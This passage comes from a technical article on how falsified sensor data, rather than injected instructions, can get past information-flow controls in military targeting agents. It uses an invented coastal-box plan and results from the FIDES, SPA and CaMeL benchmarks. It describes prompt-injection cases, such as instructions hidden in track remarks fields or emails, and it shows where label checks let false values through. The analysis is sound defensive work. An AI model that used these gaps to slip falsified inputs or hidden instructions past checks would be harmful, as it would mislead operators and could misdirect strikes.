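# False data in the permitted inputs of military targeting and tasking agents

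## From sensor reading to tool call in a targeting agent

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon to it and check the result. Most of the work is clerical. Analysts gather reports from radars, satellites, drones and intercepted radio traffic, determine which reports concern the same object, and give a commander a candidate target with a position and a description. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI, dates decision-support software to the 1970s. In the 2020s, some of this software began to include large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. Some of those models run as agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person involved in each one.

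A targeting agent has to act on outside facts, such as where a ship is, whose it is, and when it will sail. Adversaries have good reason to falsify these facts, and did so long before computers. Much of the security work on agents deals with a different attack, in which hostile text makes the agent do something its operator never asked for. Defences against that attack do little about a wrong number in a field the agent is meant to read.

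### Agents, tool calls and injected instructions

In the technical sense, an agent is a program in which a language model chooses or writes the steps and calls tools to carry them out. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for AI entities that perform tasks for a user, "such as running a scheduled search or executing an email campaign". A tool is an ordinary software function that, for example, searches a database, sends a message or points a camera. The model can only write text, so it acts by writing a request, called a tool call, that names a function and supplies the values it needs, called arguments. In `task_sensor(point)`, the function is `task_sensor` and the argument is `point`.

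Suppose an office agent has to read an invoice and pay it. Its control flow is the sequence of tool calls, which here is opening the invoice and then making the payment. Its data flow is the path the values take. In this case, the account number and the amount go from the invoice into the arguments of the payment call.

A fraudster could hide a sentence in an invoice that tells the model to forward the company's mailbox as well. If the model follows it, it makes a tool call that nobody asked for. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. The fraudster could instead send an invoice with his own account number on it, and the agent would pay it, as it was designed to do. Developers can block much of the injection with information-flow control, which labels every value by origin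 and checks the labels before each tool call. The false account number is harder to block because the agent has to get an account number from somewhere to pay any invoice.

### Tracks, positions and sensor tasking

In a targeting agent, tracks take the place of the invoice. Each radar reading gives the approximate distance and direction of something that reflected the radar's signal. Tracking software determines whether a new reading belongs to an object it already follows and, if so, updates its estimate of the object's position and motion. This running estimate, stored under a number, is called a track, and a track feed is the stream of tracks that one system sends to others. A track is therefore already a conclusion drawn from readings, and the agent receiving the feed usually doesn't get the readings themselves.

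Each track carries an identity, which classifies the object as hostile, friendly, neutral or unknown. Software or an operator assigns this identity from the available evidence, some of which the object supplies about itself. The evidence can include a transponder reply, a ship's own radio broadcast, the type of radar on board, or how the object behaves.

Positions come with an estimated error, commonly stated as the radius of a circle that should contain the true position nine times in ten. A radius of 20 metres may be good enough to aim a weapon, while a radius of two kilometres is good enough only to tell another sensor where to look. The estimate covers noise, bad geometry and old readings, but not deliberate deception. Someone who invents a position can often make it look as precise as they like, so a false position can arrive with a very small radius.

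*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, classifies battlefield problems as puzzles or mysteries, a distinction taken from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Puzzles, such as sorting sensor tracks and matching signals to known emitters, have a right answer that more data and computing power help to find. Mysteries involve intent and deception, and more data may not resolve them. Pfaff assigns puzzles to machines and mysteries to commanders. This division is sensible, but an adversary who plants a false track introduces deception into the work assigned to machines.

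A track can lead to two kinds of action, sensor tasking and target nomination. Sensor tasking tells a sensor where to look, when, and what for. Sensors are scarce, so if a false position sends a drone to empty water, the drone can't watch something else, and the adversary gains even if nobody fires. Target nomination is the formal proposal to add an object to the list of things to attack, and it comes well before any order to fire. In the 72-hour US cycle for planning air strikes, staff spend about 24 hours developing, nominating and ranking targets before they choose weapons, allocate aircraft and write the order. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that staffs have lately done most of the nomination stage in Excel and PowerPoint, and that versions end up differing between commands.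 The study recommends a single data platform to keep every command's copy the same, but such a platform would also copy a false entry to every command.

### What armed forces use in 2026

The best documented system is Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017, and its lead software firm is Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video for objects and draw a yellow box round each candidate. A user picks a candidate, compares the available strike assets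 by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how Maven, after human approval, can also send the target's details and the fire order straight into the Army's artillery control system, so nobody has to retype the coordinates. They count this as a gain because retyping is slow and causes errors. They are surely right about that, but sending the data directly also removes a chance for a clerk to notice a number that looks wrong.

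Use of the system has grown fast. CSIS cites a reported 20,000 users in May 2025, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives a Pentagon official's figure of more than 100,000 in September 2026. Every combatant command, the top level of US joint headquarters, had it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its units, including reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) adds officials' claim that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran, about one every three minutes, in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of early 2026. That figure comes from the people who run the system, and it does not separate targets Maven's software found during the fighting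 from those already on a list.

Maven also includes language models. CSIS, working from unpublished Palantir documents, lists a component named Maven Agent Studio, which gives users "interactive assistants equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools". That comes close to an agent in the technical sense, though CSIS does not list the tools. The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, announced a newer programme, Agent Network, in June 2026. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, are contractors. An intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many defence offices are starting to deploy agents and that people can build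 their own. The official conceded that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

Officials consistently say that humans decide what to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and the department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". These are statements of policy, and no outside body has published an audit of how approvals work in practice. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways accept that humans formally authorise strikes but question how much control this gives them, because the system has already shaped the choice by the time a human sees it. They also point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous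 weapons but leaves out software that only recommends targets. They list spoofed sensor data among the ways such software could fail.

### Agents with authority of their own

An agent with direct authority over a sensor or weapon differs from a decision-support system, which only makes recommendations. Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. The public record on agents with direct authority is uneven.

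Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically once operators switched that mode on. They used expert systems, an early form of AI, rather than language models. More recent claims come from Ukraine. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian drone developer's account, which surfaced in June 2026, of ten drones that lost their communications link and then found and attacked targets using onboard AI. A month later, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its wreck held an Nvidia chip and cameras but no apparent antenna for an operator, so Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had flown autonomously. These claims rest on a developer's word and an inference from wreckage, and neither case involves a language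 model that calls tools.

Language-model agents with authority to attack are at the planning stage, and the clearest plan concerns computer networks. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarises contractor documents that The Intercept uncovered. They describe an Army tool that would find and disable targets on an adversary's network and that "must operate with minimal human oversight". It is not known whether a working version exists. Army Cyber Command already runs agents, and MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that its commander said in October 2026 that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop" and that the command means to widen the agents' autonomy as they prove themselves. Agent Network could gain autonomy in the same way. Help Net Security describes its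 remit under the January 2026 strategy as running from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. That remit is wider than the advisory role in the June announcement. The Pentagon is also setting up a command for autonomous weapons, which was proposed in October and had its first deadlines by December, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

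An agent that tasks sensors on its own authority is hypothetical for now. Neither CSIS's account of Maven nor the Agent Network announcement describes one. It would be a small extension of what they do describe, and less contentious than giving an agent control of a weapon, because a wrongly aimed camera does not directly hurt anyone.

### The coastal box

The following invented agent watches a 100-by-100-kilometre area of coast and sea. It may task sensors by itself and nominate targets, but a human decides what happens to each nomination. A language model wrote the agent's plan from an operator's request before any outside data came in, and ordinary software now runs the plan line by line. An asterisk marks every value that an adversary could influence.

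```
1  tracks*   = read_tracks(area = COASTAL_BOX)
2  hostile*  = select(tracks*, identity* is "hostile")
3  for each track* in hostile*:
4      image*    = task_sensor(point = track.position*)
5      schedule* = read_schedule(near = track.position*)
6      time*     = extract_time(schedule*)
7      nominate(position = track.position*, identity = track.identity*, time = time*)
```

Line 1 fetches the tracks in the box, and line 2 keeps the hostile ones. For each of these, line 4 sends a sensor to take an image. The image goes into the file that an analyst opens when the nomination arrives, but no line of the plan compares the image with the track. Line 5 searches for an intercepted movement schedule that fits the track's position. The schedule is free text, so in line 6 a language model reads it and returns a time. Line 7 makes the nomination.

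The only values without an asterisk are the box the operator drew, the word "hostile", which the operator also chose, and the names and order of the tools, which the plan fixes. Everything else comes from outside. An asterisk does not mean that a value is false, or even suspect. A real enemy ship influences its own position by sailing, and the feed exists to report that position. The intercepted schedule is the extreme case, because the adversary's staff wrote all of it, perhaps for their own captains and perhaps for whoever was listening.

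The position determines what the sensor photographs in line 4 and which schedule the agent reads in line 5, so a wrong position can also lead to a wrong time. An adversary who controls identities can change how often the agent calls its tools. Lines 4 to 7 never run for a hostile ship that appears in the feed as neutral, and they run one extra time for a fishing boat that appears as hostile. The adversary still cannot add a tool that the plan does not contain or change the order of the calls.

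Suppose someone hides an instruction in the remarks field of a track record in the feed, telling the agent to drop a certain vessel or send its findings elsewhere. If the instruction succeeded in changing the seven lines, a call would be missing or a new one would appear, and anyone who compared the log with the plan could see the difference. Now suppose the feed contains no instruction, but one track is eight kilometres from the ship it represents. The agent reads the feed, selects the track, tasks the sensor, reads the schedule and makes the nomination. The log matches the plan line for line, even though the position in line 7 is wrong.

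## What information-flow control checks and what it lets through

Information-flow control works well against the hidden instruction in the remarks field. The method comes from older computer security, where it keeps secrets out of public files, but it can also keep doubtful data away from important actions. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post for software developers, reduces it to three steps: label the data, carry the labels along as the agent works, and check them before each tool call. None of these steps tests whether a value is true, so the track that is eight kilometres off gets the same treatment as an accurate one.

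### Labels and the check before a tool call

The two kinds of label are confidentiality labels, which record who may read a value, and integrity labels, which record how far the system's operator trusts the value's source. Only integrity labels matter for a false position.

The simplest integrity scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) places T below U, written T ⊑ U, and combines labels with an operation called the join, written ⊔. The join of two labels is the lowest label at or above both, so T ⊔ T = T, and any join that includes U is U. An ordered set of labels with such an operation is called an integrity lattice.

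A value the agent derives from other values takes the join of their labels, which is the least trusted label among them. If software averages a position from the feed with a position the operator typed in, the average is untrusted. For a tool result, the join also includes the labels of any stored data the tool read, so `read_tracks` returns untrusted tracks even when its only input is the operator's own box. A language model's answer is harder to label, because nobody can easily tell which part of the prompt it came from. Costa and colleagues therefore give the answer the join of the labels on everything in the prompt.

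Labels can carry more detail than a grade. Costa and colleagues describe another version in which a label lists everyone who could have written the value, and the join of two labels is the union of their lists. If a model extracted a time from an intercepted schedule, the time's label would list the enemy staff who wrote the schedule.

The check comes just before a tool call. Write ℓ(f) for the label of the decision to call tool f, and ℓ(a₁) to ℓ(aₙ) for the labels of its arguments. The consequential-action policy, which applies to any tool whose effects matter, is then:

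```
allow f(a₁, …, aₙ)  if and only if  ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = T
```

The term ℓ(f) is T if the model chose the call after seeing only trusted text, and U if outside text was in its prompt. This label defeats prompt injection because an instruction in the remarks field can only work if the model reads it, and from then on every call the model proposes has ℓ(f) = U and fails the check. Ordinary software computes the labels, so even a persuasive instruction can't change them.

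The crudest way to build information-flow control is to keep one label for the whole conversation. An experimental version in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, works that way and updates the label with every tool result. Once a targeting agent built like this had read the track feed, it could take no consequential action for the rest of the session. In tests by Costa and colleagues on simulated office tasks, a basic agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without this crude check and 37.5% with it.

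### FIDES, SPA and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to recover some of those lost tasks. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If a task requires reading the data, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads it, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable. (FIDES can also show the planner a very short answer, such as a yes or no.) The planner's context stays trusted, so ℓ(f) stays T even when an argument is U.

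Their first worked example shows what follows. A user asks the agent to read the top three emails and send them to a colleague as a Slack message. The plan has two calls:

```
read_emails(number = 3)
send_message(to = user, message = #read_emails_0)
```

The formula above would block the second call because strangers wrote the emails. Costa and colleagues apply a weaker policy, which treats a call as safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. The plan passes because untrusted data affected the arguments to `send_message` but not the choice to call it. In their next example, the quarantined model summarises the emails first, and they point out that one of the emails could contain an instruction to return an empty summary. Where that matters, they write, the policy can also require trusted arguments.

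*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the model write the complete plan in a small purpose-built language before any tool runs. A verifier then works through the plan line by line, determines the label each value will have, and compares it with the minimum level the deployer has set for each tool. If any argument in a call falls below the minimum, the verifier rejects the whole plan. The planner gets no second attempt, because repeated attempts could give hostile content a way to influence the plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, but its output inherits the labels of its input, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

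Girrens and Wang start from an example close to the invoice fraud described earlier. An agent stores an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay it. They count a false account number in that invoice as an attack in its own right, even if the agent takes exactly the steps the user wanted.

The third design, CaMeL, comes from Google DeepMind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work between two models and an interpreter. A privileged model turns the user's request into a restricted Python program, and a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. The interpreter runs the program and attaches a record to every value, listing where the value came from and who may read it. Each tool can have its own policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the arguments with their records and returns allow or deny. An injection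 that reaches the quarantined model "can only alter the value bound to a variable", and the policy of the tool that receives the altered value must then catch it. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before it runs, and one of its sample rules forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source.

Girrens and Wang object that CaMeL's guarantee is only as good as the policies people write for it. This is true, but SPA also depends on the minimum level that someone sets for each tool. As far as integrity goes, the three designs mostly differ in which arguments have to be trusted. Let R(f) be the set of arguments of tool f that must carry the label T. The general rule is then:

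```
allow f(a₁, …, aₙ)  if and only if  ℓ(f) ⊔ (the join of ℓ(aᵢ) for all aᵢ in R(f)) = T
```

If R(f) contains every argument, this is the consequential-action policy, and SPA applies it to any tool with a high minimum. If R(f) is empty, it is the weaker policy that lets the Slack message through. CaMeL lets the deployer choose R(f) for each tool. FIDES can do this too, and Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient for `send_message` but not a trusted message.

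### The coastal-box plan under each rule

The plan for the coastal box makes five tool calls. Line 2, which selects the hostile tracks, is ordinary software with no effect outside the agent. In the table, "choice only" means R(f) is empty, and "every argument" means R(f) is full for the two consequential tools, `task_sensor` and `nominate`.

| Line | Tool call | Untrusted arguments | Choice only | Every argument |
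|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_tracks` | none | allowed | allowed |
| 4 | `task_sensor` | position | allowed | blocked |
| 5 | `read_schedule` | position | allowed | allowed, as it only reads |
| 6 | `extract_time` | schedule | allowed | allowed, as it only reads |
| 7 | `nominate` | position, identity, time | allowed | blocked |

The "choice only" column has no blocked calls because the model wrote the plan before any outside data came in. This rule protects the plan against an instruction in the remarks field, but it does nothing about the track that is eight kilometres off.

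If the rule applies to every argument, the agent is useless. SPA checks the plan before running it, so it would reject the whole plan because of line 4, and the agent would never read the tracks. (SPA also counts the label of the list that a loop runs over, and that label alone would block both calls.) CaMeL would start the program and stop at line 4. Both would stop the agent because of where the position came from, so they would do so even on a day when every track in the feed was accurate.

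The labels still show an assessor exactly which arguments come from the outside world. In this plan's two consequential calls, these are the position in line 4 and all three arguments in line 7. The analyst who opens the nomination file could also see its labels, much as Costa and colleagues suggest marking untrusted text on the user's screen. But this agent would mark every nomination, so the mark wouldn't help the analyst pick out the false one.

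### What the experiments counted as an attack

The published results for these systems look much better than the table suggests. Most of them come from AgentDojo, a set of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. AgentDojo also has a list of injection tasks, which are things an attacker might want done, such as inviting an outsider into a Slack workspace. The tester pairs user tasks with injection tasks and plants instructions to carry out the injection task in the data the agent will read. A small program then checks whether the attacker's goal came about. In the version that both Microsoft and SPA used, the attacker knows which tools the agent has.

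Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A basic agent with no checks let 152 injections succeed. FIDES let 21 through without its policy and none with it. AgentDojo's scoring program still counted three successes against the full system, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after reading them by hand. They discounted some cases because the policy had blocked the call, and others because the action was harmless, such as creating a calendar entry with no guests. They also discounted injections that change only what the agent writes. One of these gets a travel assistant to recommend a place the attacker chose, and Costa and colleagues say they do not protect against it. That is reasonable for a travel assistant, but a target nomination with a wrong position fails in the same way, because the agent's steps are right and the content is false.

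Two choices in the set-up make the result even weaker evidence about false values. First, for 21 of the 27 tools that Costa and colleagues list, including `send_money`, the policy checks only the label of the call, not the labels of its arguments. Second, AgentDojo comes without integrity labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task plants text in it. They chose this rule to get a clear baseline, and it suits a test of injected text, but it leaves the amounts and dates of bank transactions trusted. In one task, the user asked the agent to change the account password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's subject line. The policy allowed this because the amount counted as trusted, although anyone who can send a payment can choose its size. The same labelling would mark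 track positions as trusted, because attackers don't usually plant text in coordinate fields.

Girrens and Wang checked every argument. They ran SPA with a small 2026 model, GPT-5.4 nano, on 949 pairings of a user task with an injection. They also built a multi-query version of the benchmark, which splits each task into two to five requests so that later requests depend on stored results.

| SPA | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
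|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, label check off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo, label check on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-query, label check off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Multi-query, label check on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Fixing the plan in advance provided nearly all the protection. With the label check off, only four of the 949 attacks succeeded, so the check prevented four attacks and lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. The 0.2% attack success rate that remains in the multi-query version may not reflect real successes. It includes two travel runs that the scoring program counted as successes although SPA had rejected the plan. If the multi-query version has about as many attack runs as the original, those two runs account for the entire 0.2%.

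All four successful attacks came from a single banking task in which, according to Costa and colleagues, the agent reads a file and schedules a transaction based on its contents. SPA's planner never receives the contents of files, so the injected text cannot have changed the plan. The attacks must have worked through the values the plan passed along, which makes them the closest thing in these experiments to a false position. The label check stopped all four by keeping file values out of the payment tool, but the task requires the tool to use those values even when there is no attack.

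Many other legitimate tasks follow the same pattern. With the label check on, about 53% of single-query trials ended in a rejection by the check. About 37% reached execution, compared with 81% when the check was off. Girrens and Wang attribute this to legitimate tasks that feed one tool's output into a more consequential tool, and they call the trade-off inherent to strict integrity rules. FIDES, whose policy mostly does not check the arguments, lost between 4.5 and 16.2 points when Costa and colleagues switched the policy on. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect a smaller loss from a policy that checks less.

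A third experiment shows how little AgentDojo-style tests depend on the arguments of tool calls. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended both CaMeL and AgentDojo to groups of agents that call one another. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.0% of the time with the extended version. They used no tool policies, so nothing restricted the arguments of any call. They left the policies out partly because any particular set would have been an arbitrary choice that affected the results. Since the system stopped every attack without any rule about arguments, the benchmark is measuring whether attackers can change the agent's steps.

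None of these studies includes an attack that supplies a false value without an instruction. Girrens and Wang come closest to acknowledging this gap when they list attacker-controlled values that later become sensitive arguments among the attacks future work should test. The zero attack success rates are good evidence that an agent with a protected plan will keep to it, but there is no measured success rate for a false track under any of the three designs.

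### An exception for the position

A working coastal-box agent has to leave `position` out of R(`task_sensor`) and R(`nominate`), because every position in the feed is untrusted and including it would make both calls fail on every run. Once it is left out, nothing in the formula depends on the position. The check computes its verdict from labels alone, so a position passes whether it is eight kilometres off or eighty. The deployer also has to exempt the identity and the time in line 7, since a nomination without them would be of little use.

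This problem arises only for arguments that the task itself takes from outside. In the Slack example, the user names the recipient, so the deployer can put `recipient` in R(f) without losing anything. In the coastal-box plan, the user supplies only one argument, the area in line 1, and it is already safe. Strict rules work well when the important arguments come from the user and the unimportant ones from outside, but in targeting the important ones come from outside.

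The deployer can make the exception for one tool and not the other, for example by letting the agent point a sensor at an untrusted position but not nominate it as a target. A false track can then waste sensor time, but it can't reach the target list unless a person enters it. This is sensible for a cautious operator, but the staffs who now compile target lists in spreadsheets would still have to handle these nominations, the half of the job they would most like to hand over.

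CaMeL offers another partial solution. Its policies are programs that can read a value as well as its record, so a policy could refuse any position outside the coastal box. That would catch the crudest errors. No label can replace this test of the value, but the test would still accept any position within the box's 10,000 square kilometres.

Besides allowing or denying an action, Microsoft's prototypes can ask a person to decide. This works when violations are rare. In the coastal box, every hostile track would trigger a question, and the warning would be the same for true and false tracks because both come from the same untrusted feed. Microsoft says that routine human approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance".

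The deployer could also label the whole feed as trusted, as the label-aware version of GitHub's tool server does with everything from private repositories. Line 4 would then pass under the strictest rule, and so would line 7 if the deployer also labelled the intercepted schedules as trusted. Raising a label this way is a form of endorsement, and without a check of the values, it marks every false position in the feed as trusted.

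### Finer labels

The strict rule may fail partly because the labels are too coarse. When a model answers from a long prompt, its answer inherits the label of every document in the prompt, including those it didn't use. Untrusted labels then spread to values that no untrusted source influenced, which the literature calls label creep. SPA may have lost some tasks this way, although Girrens and Wang attribute the losses mainly to data that did flow in from outside.

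The best recent attempt to reduce label creep is *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that 12 to 14% of the inputs that programs insert into their prompts have no influence on the model's output. The study used real open-source code with reconstructed input values. Sightline detects these inputs from the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each new word draws on each earlier one. A classifier trained on labelled examples turns the weights into a score for each input, and inputs that score below a threshold lose their label. A separate calibration step sets the threshold so that the average share of real influences Sightline misses stays below a chosen limit.

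Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on 120 tool-call turns recorded from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, working as an agent on AgentDojo tasks under attack. With the limit on misses set at 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the false labels and missed 3.9% of the real influences. They then applied a FIDES-style policy that blocks any consequential call carrying an untrusted label. It blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. Many false labels can therefore be removed while still stopping injections, which could recover a good part of the lost work for office agents with long prompts.

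Sightline would not help with the coastal box, because better tracking only makes labels more accurate about where values come from, and the untrusted labels there are already correct. The position in line 4 goes from the feed to the sensor without passing through a language model, so its origin is clear. The time in line 7 does pass through a model, but the model takes it from the intercepted schedule. Xu and colleagues count an input as a real influence if the output copies or transforms its content, so a perfect version of Sightline would keep the untrusted label on the time. If Sightline removed the label, in one of its rare mistakes, a time written by the enemy's staff would count as trusted.

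A more promising refinement is to use more than two levels of trust, and SPA allows any finite number. With such levels and a separate rule for each argument, a deployer could rank the force's own radar above a ship's own radio broadcast and require the radar's level for a nominated position. This would keep out positions that rest only on a ship's broadcast. But a track usually combines several kinds of reading, and the join rule gives it the level of the least trusted one, so a single broadcast report would lower a good radar track to the broadcast's level. To avoid this, the feed would have to deliver the separate readings with their origins, but agents usually receive only the finished track. Even with perfect records of origin, the label would identify the instrument but would not show whether it had been deceived. If someone had deceived the radar, the track that is eight kilometres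 off would arrive with the higher label, and its position would pass the check in line 7.

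## How much one permitted value lets an adversary decide

The exceptions for position, identity and time let outside values into the coastal-box agent's tool calls. An adversary who falsifies one of these permitted values can affect the agent's actions only where the plan uses that value, and the effect depends on how the plan uses it.

### Where, whether and how often

The position is an argument, so it determines where an action lands. The identity determines whether an action happens, because line 2 drops every track that isn't marked hostile. The identity has no further effect at line 7, because every track that reaches it is marked hostile and so the nomination's identity argument is always the same.

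The list of hostile tracks determines how often the action happens. Suppose the box contains 40 tracks and each image takes ten minutes of camera time. An adversary who made all 40 appear hostile would occupy one camera for six hours and forty minutes, even if every position in the feed were accurate.

### Decisions based on untrusted data

Security researchers call it an explicit flow when a program copies a value into an argument or computes the argument from it. An implicit flow occurs when a value affects only which steps the program runs. The labels on arguments don't show implicit flows, as in this variation on the plan, where `HARBOUR_MOUTH` is a fixed point that the operator typed in.

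```
for each track* in tracks*:
    if track.identity* is "hostile":
        task_sensor(point = HARBOUR_MOUTH)
```

The camera command's only argument is trusted, but an adversary who controls a track's identity can still decide whether the camera turns towards the harbour mouth.

SPA, the design that verifies a whole plan before running it, handles this with a program-counter label. The label, written pc, records how far the operator can trust the decisions that lead to the current line. It starts out as the label of the user's request. When the verifier enters a branch or a loop, it joins the label of the condition or the list to pc:

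```
inside a branch on condition p:   pc′ = pc ⊔ ℓ(p)
inside a loop over list v:        pc′ = pc ⊔ ℓ(v)
```

Every call inside the branch or loop then has pc′ joined to the labels of its arguments. In the harbour example pc′ = U, so the call fails if `task_sensor` requires trusted input. Both halves of an if-else get the same label, because the verifier works before any data arrives and can't know which half will run. Values created inside a branch also disappear when the branch ends, so later lines can't pick up the influence from them. (Girrens and Wang put trusted labels at the top of their ordering, but the effect is the same.)

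Exempting the position from SPA's check is not enough. The list of hostile tracks comes from the feed, so pc′ = U throughout lines 4 to 7, and both consequential calls would fail even if every argument were exempt. SPA applies one minimum level per tool to pc′ and the arguments together, so a deployer who lowers the minimum for `task_sensor` lets outsiders influence where the camera points, whether it moves and how often. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument as future work. If the decision to call the tool also had its own requirement, a deployer could accept an untrusted position but insist on a trusted decision. In the coastal box, an operator would then have to choose which tracks to pursue.

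The formal guarantee for FIDES, Microsoft's design, covers explicit flows only. Costa and colleagues state it for secrets and call it explicit secrecy. Replaying the agent's sequence of tool calls on two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets must give identical public results. The definition doesn't cover a secret's effect on which sequence the agent runs, so someone who watches the calls may still learn something. Replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted" gives the integrity version, which rules out copying a false identity into trusted data but does not stop the false identity from changing which calls the agent makes.

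Non-interference is a stronger property that covers both kinds of flow. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any call that may write public data after any call that may have read a secret. The equivalent for the coastal box would forbid every consequential call after line 1. FIDES still stops more than its guarantee covers, because the label on a tool call becomes U once the planner has read untrusted data.

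A check on tool calls can't catch a call that is never made. If a missile boat appears in the feed as neutral, the plan skips it, and a strict rule that blocks the call also leaves the boat out. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with secrets in personal assistants. An outsider asks the assistant to clean up a list that mixes true and invented facts about someone's health. The assistant deletes the invented ones and writes nothing sensitive, but the remaining entries show which facts are true.

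### Limiting influence by type

An agent that acts on outside data can't avoid all outside influence, so Costa and colleagues propose limiting the amount. In FIDES, the quarantined model that reads untrusted text can be made to answer in a fixed format, and the format becomes part of the answer's label. They rank formats by how much information each can carry:

```
yes-or-no answer  ⊑  choice from a fixed list  ⊑  free text
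```

A yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email is still untrusted, but its label also records that it can only be yes or no. A policy that would refuse free text from the same email may then let a consequential action depend on this answer, on the grounds that the untrusted source has at most one bit of influence.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner reads the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. The one-bit answer determines only whether the agent creates an event. The date, time and guests also come from the email and go into the event unchanged.

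Costa and colleagues left fixed formats out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested a similar idea on a shopping agent, a scheduling agent and a bug-fixing agent. Their quarantined model may pass only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a vetted list to the model that chooses actions. They also cap the length of lists, since a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message. They report that prompt injection's success rate fell to zero.

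In the shopping agent, for instance, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and for how relevant the review is. The model that makes the purchase receives the median scores, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page, but not the text of the reviews, so an instruction hidden in a review can at most change that review's scores.

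This kind of limit works because the permitted values have too few bits to hold an instruction. Ordinary text takes about eight bits per character, so a 60-character instruction takes about 480 bits. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, which can't hold even one character, and a position in the coastal box at 10-metre resolution can hold only about three. The limit is worth having wherever an agent's planner must read outside data.

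A false position, however, fits the permitted types. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading or bogus inputs from their threat model. They accept that such inputs can cause harm, but argue that the agent's underlying task stays the same. That is a fair boundary for a defence against prompt injection, but it leaves out false tracks. Someone who writes most of a product's reviews could control the median by lying, without any hidden instruction.

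In the experiments by Jacob and colleagues, the closest things to coordinates are the file and line numbers used by the bug-fixing agent. The quarantined model reads a bug report and passes on these numbers to show where the fault may be. A false report could send the agent to the wrong lines, much as a false track sends a camera to the wrong patch of water. Jacob and colleagues tested for a different failure, in which an injected instruction makes the agent create an unrelated file.

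### Contamination in bits

The idea of measuring outside influence in bits is older than language-model agents. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, start from a system that combines trusted and untrusted sensors, which may be acceptable if the untrusted ones "cannot corrupt the result too much". Their measure of "too much" is contamination, the amount of information that someone could learn about the untrusted inputs by looking at the trusted inputs and outputs. On average over many runs, it is:

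```
C = I(untrusted inputs, trusted outputs | trusted inputs)
```

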